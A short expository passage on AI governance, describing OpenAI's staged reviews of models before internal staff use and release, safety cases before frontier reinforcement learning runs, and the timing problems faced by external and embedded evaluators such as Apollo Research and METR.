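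OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, then restricted its use for an initial period. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a more general rule that a model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

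An external evaluator who wants to influence whether staff may use a model has to test it before the internal-use review. The checkpoint available then may differ more from the released version than a later one would. The evaluator's report would support the decision on internal use, but the developer would need new tests or a well-documented comparison of the two versions before release.

Evaluators who already work inside the company could respond more quickly. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure workspace at OpenAI and procedures for resolving disputes. These outside evaluators could warn OpenAI before its staff start using a model, but a warning would change the outcome only if OpenAI were willing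 to delay that use while it investigated.
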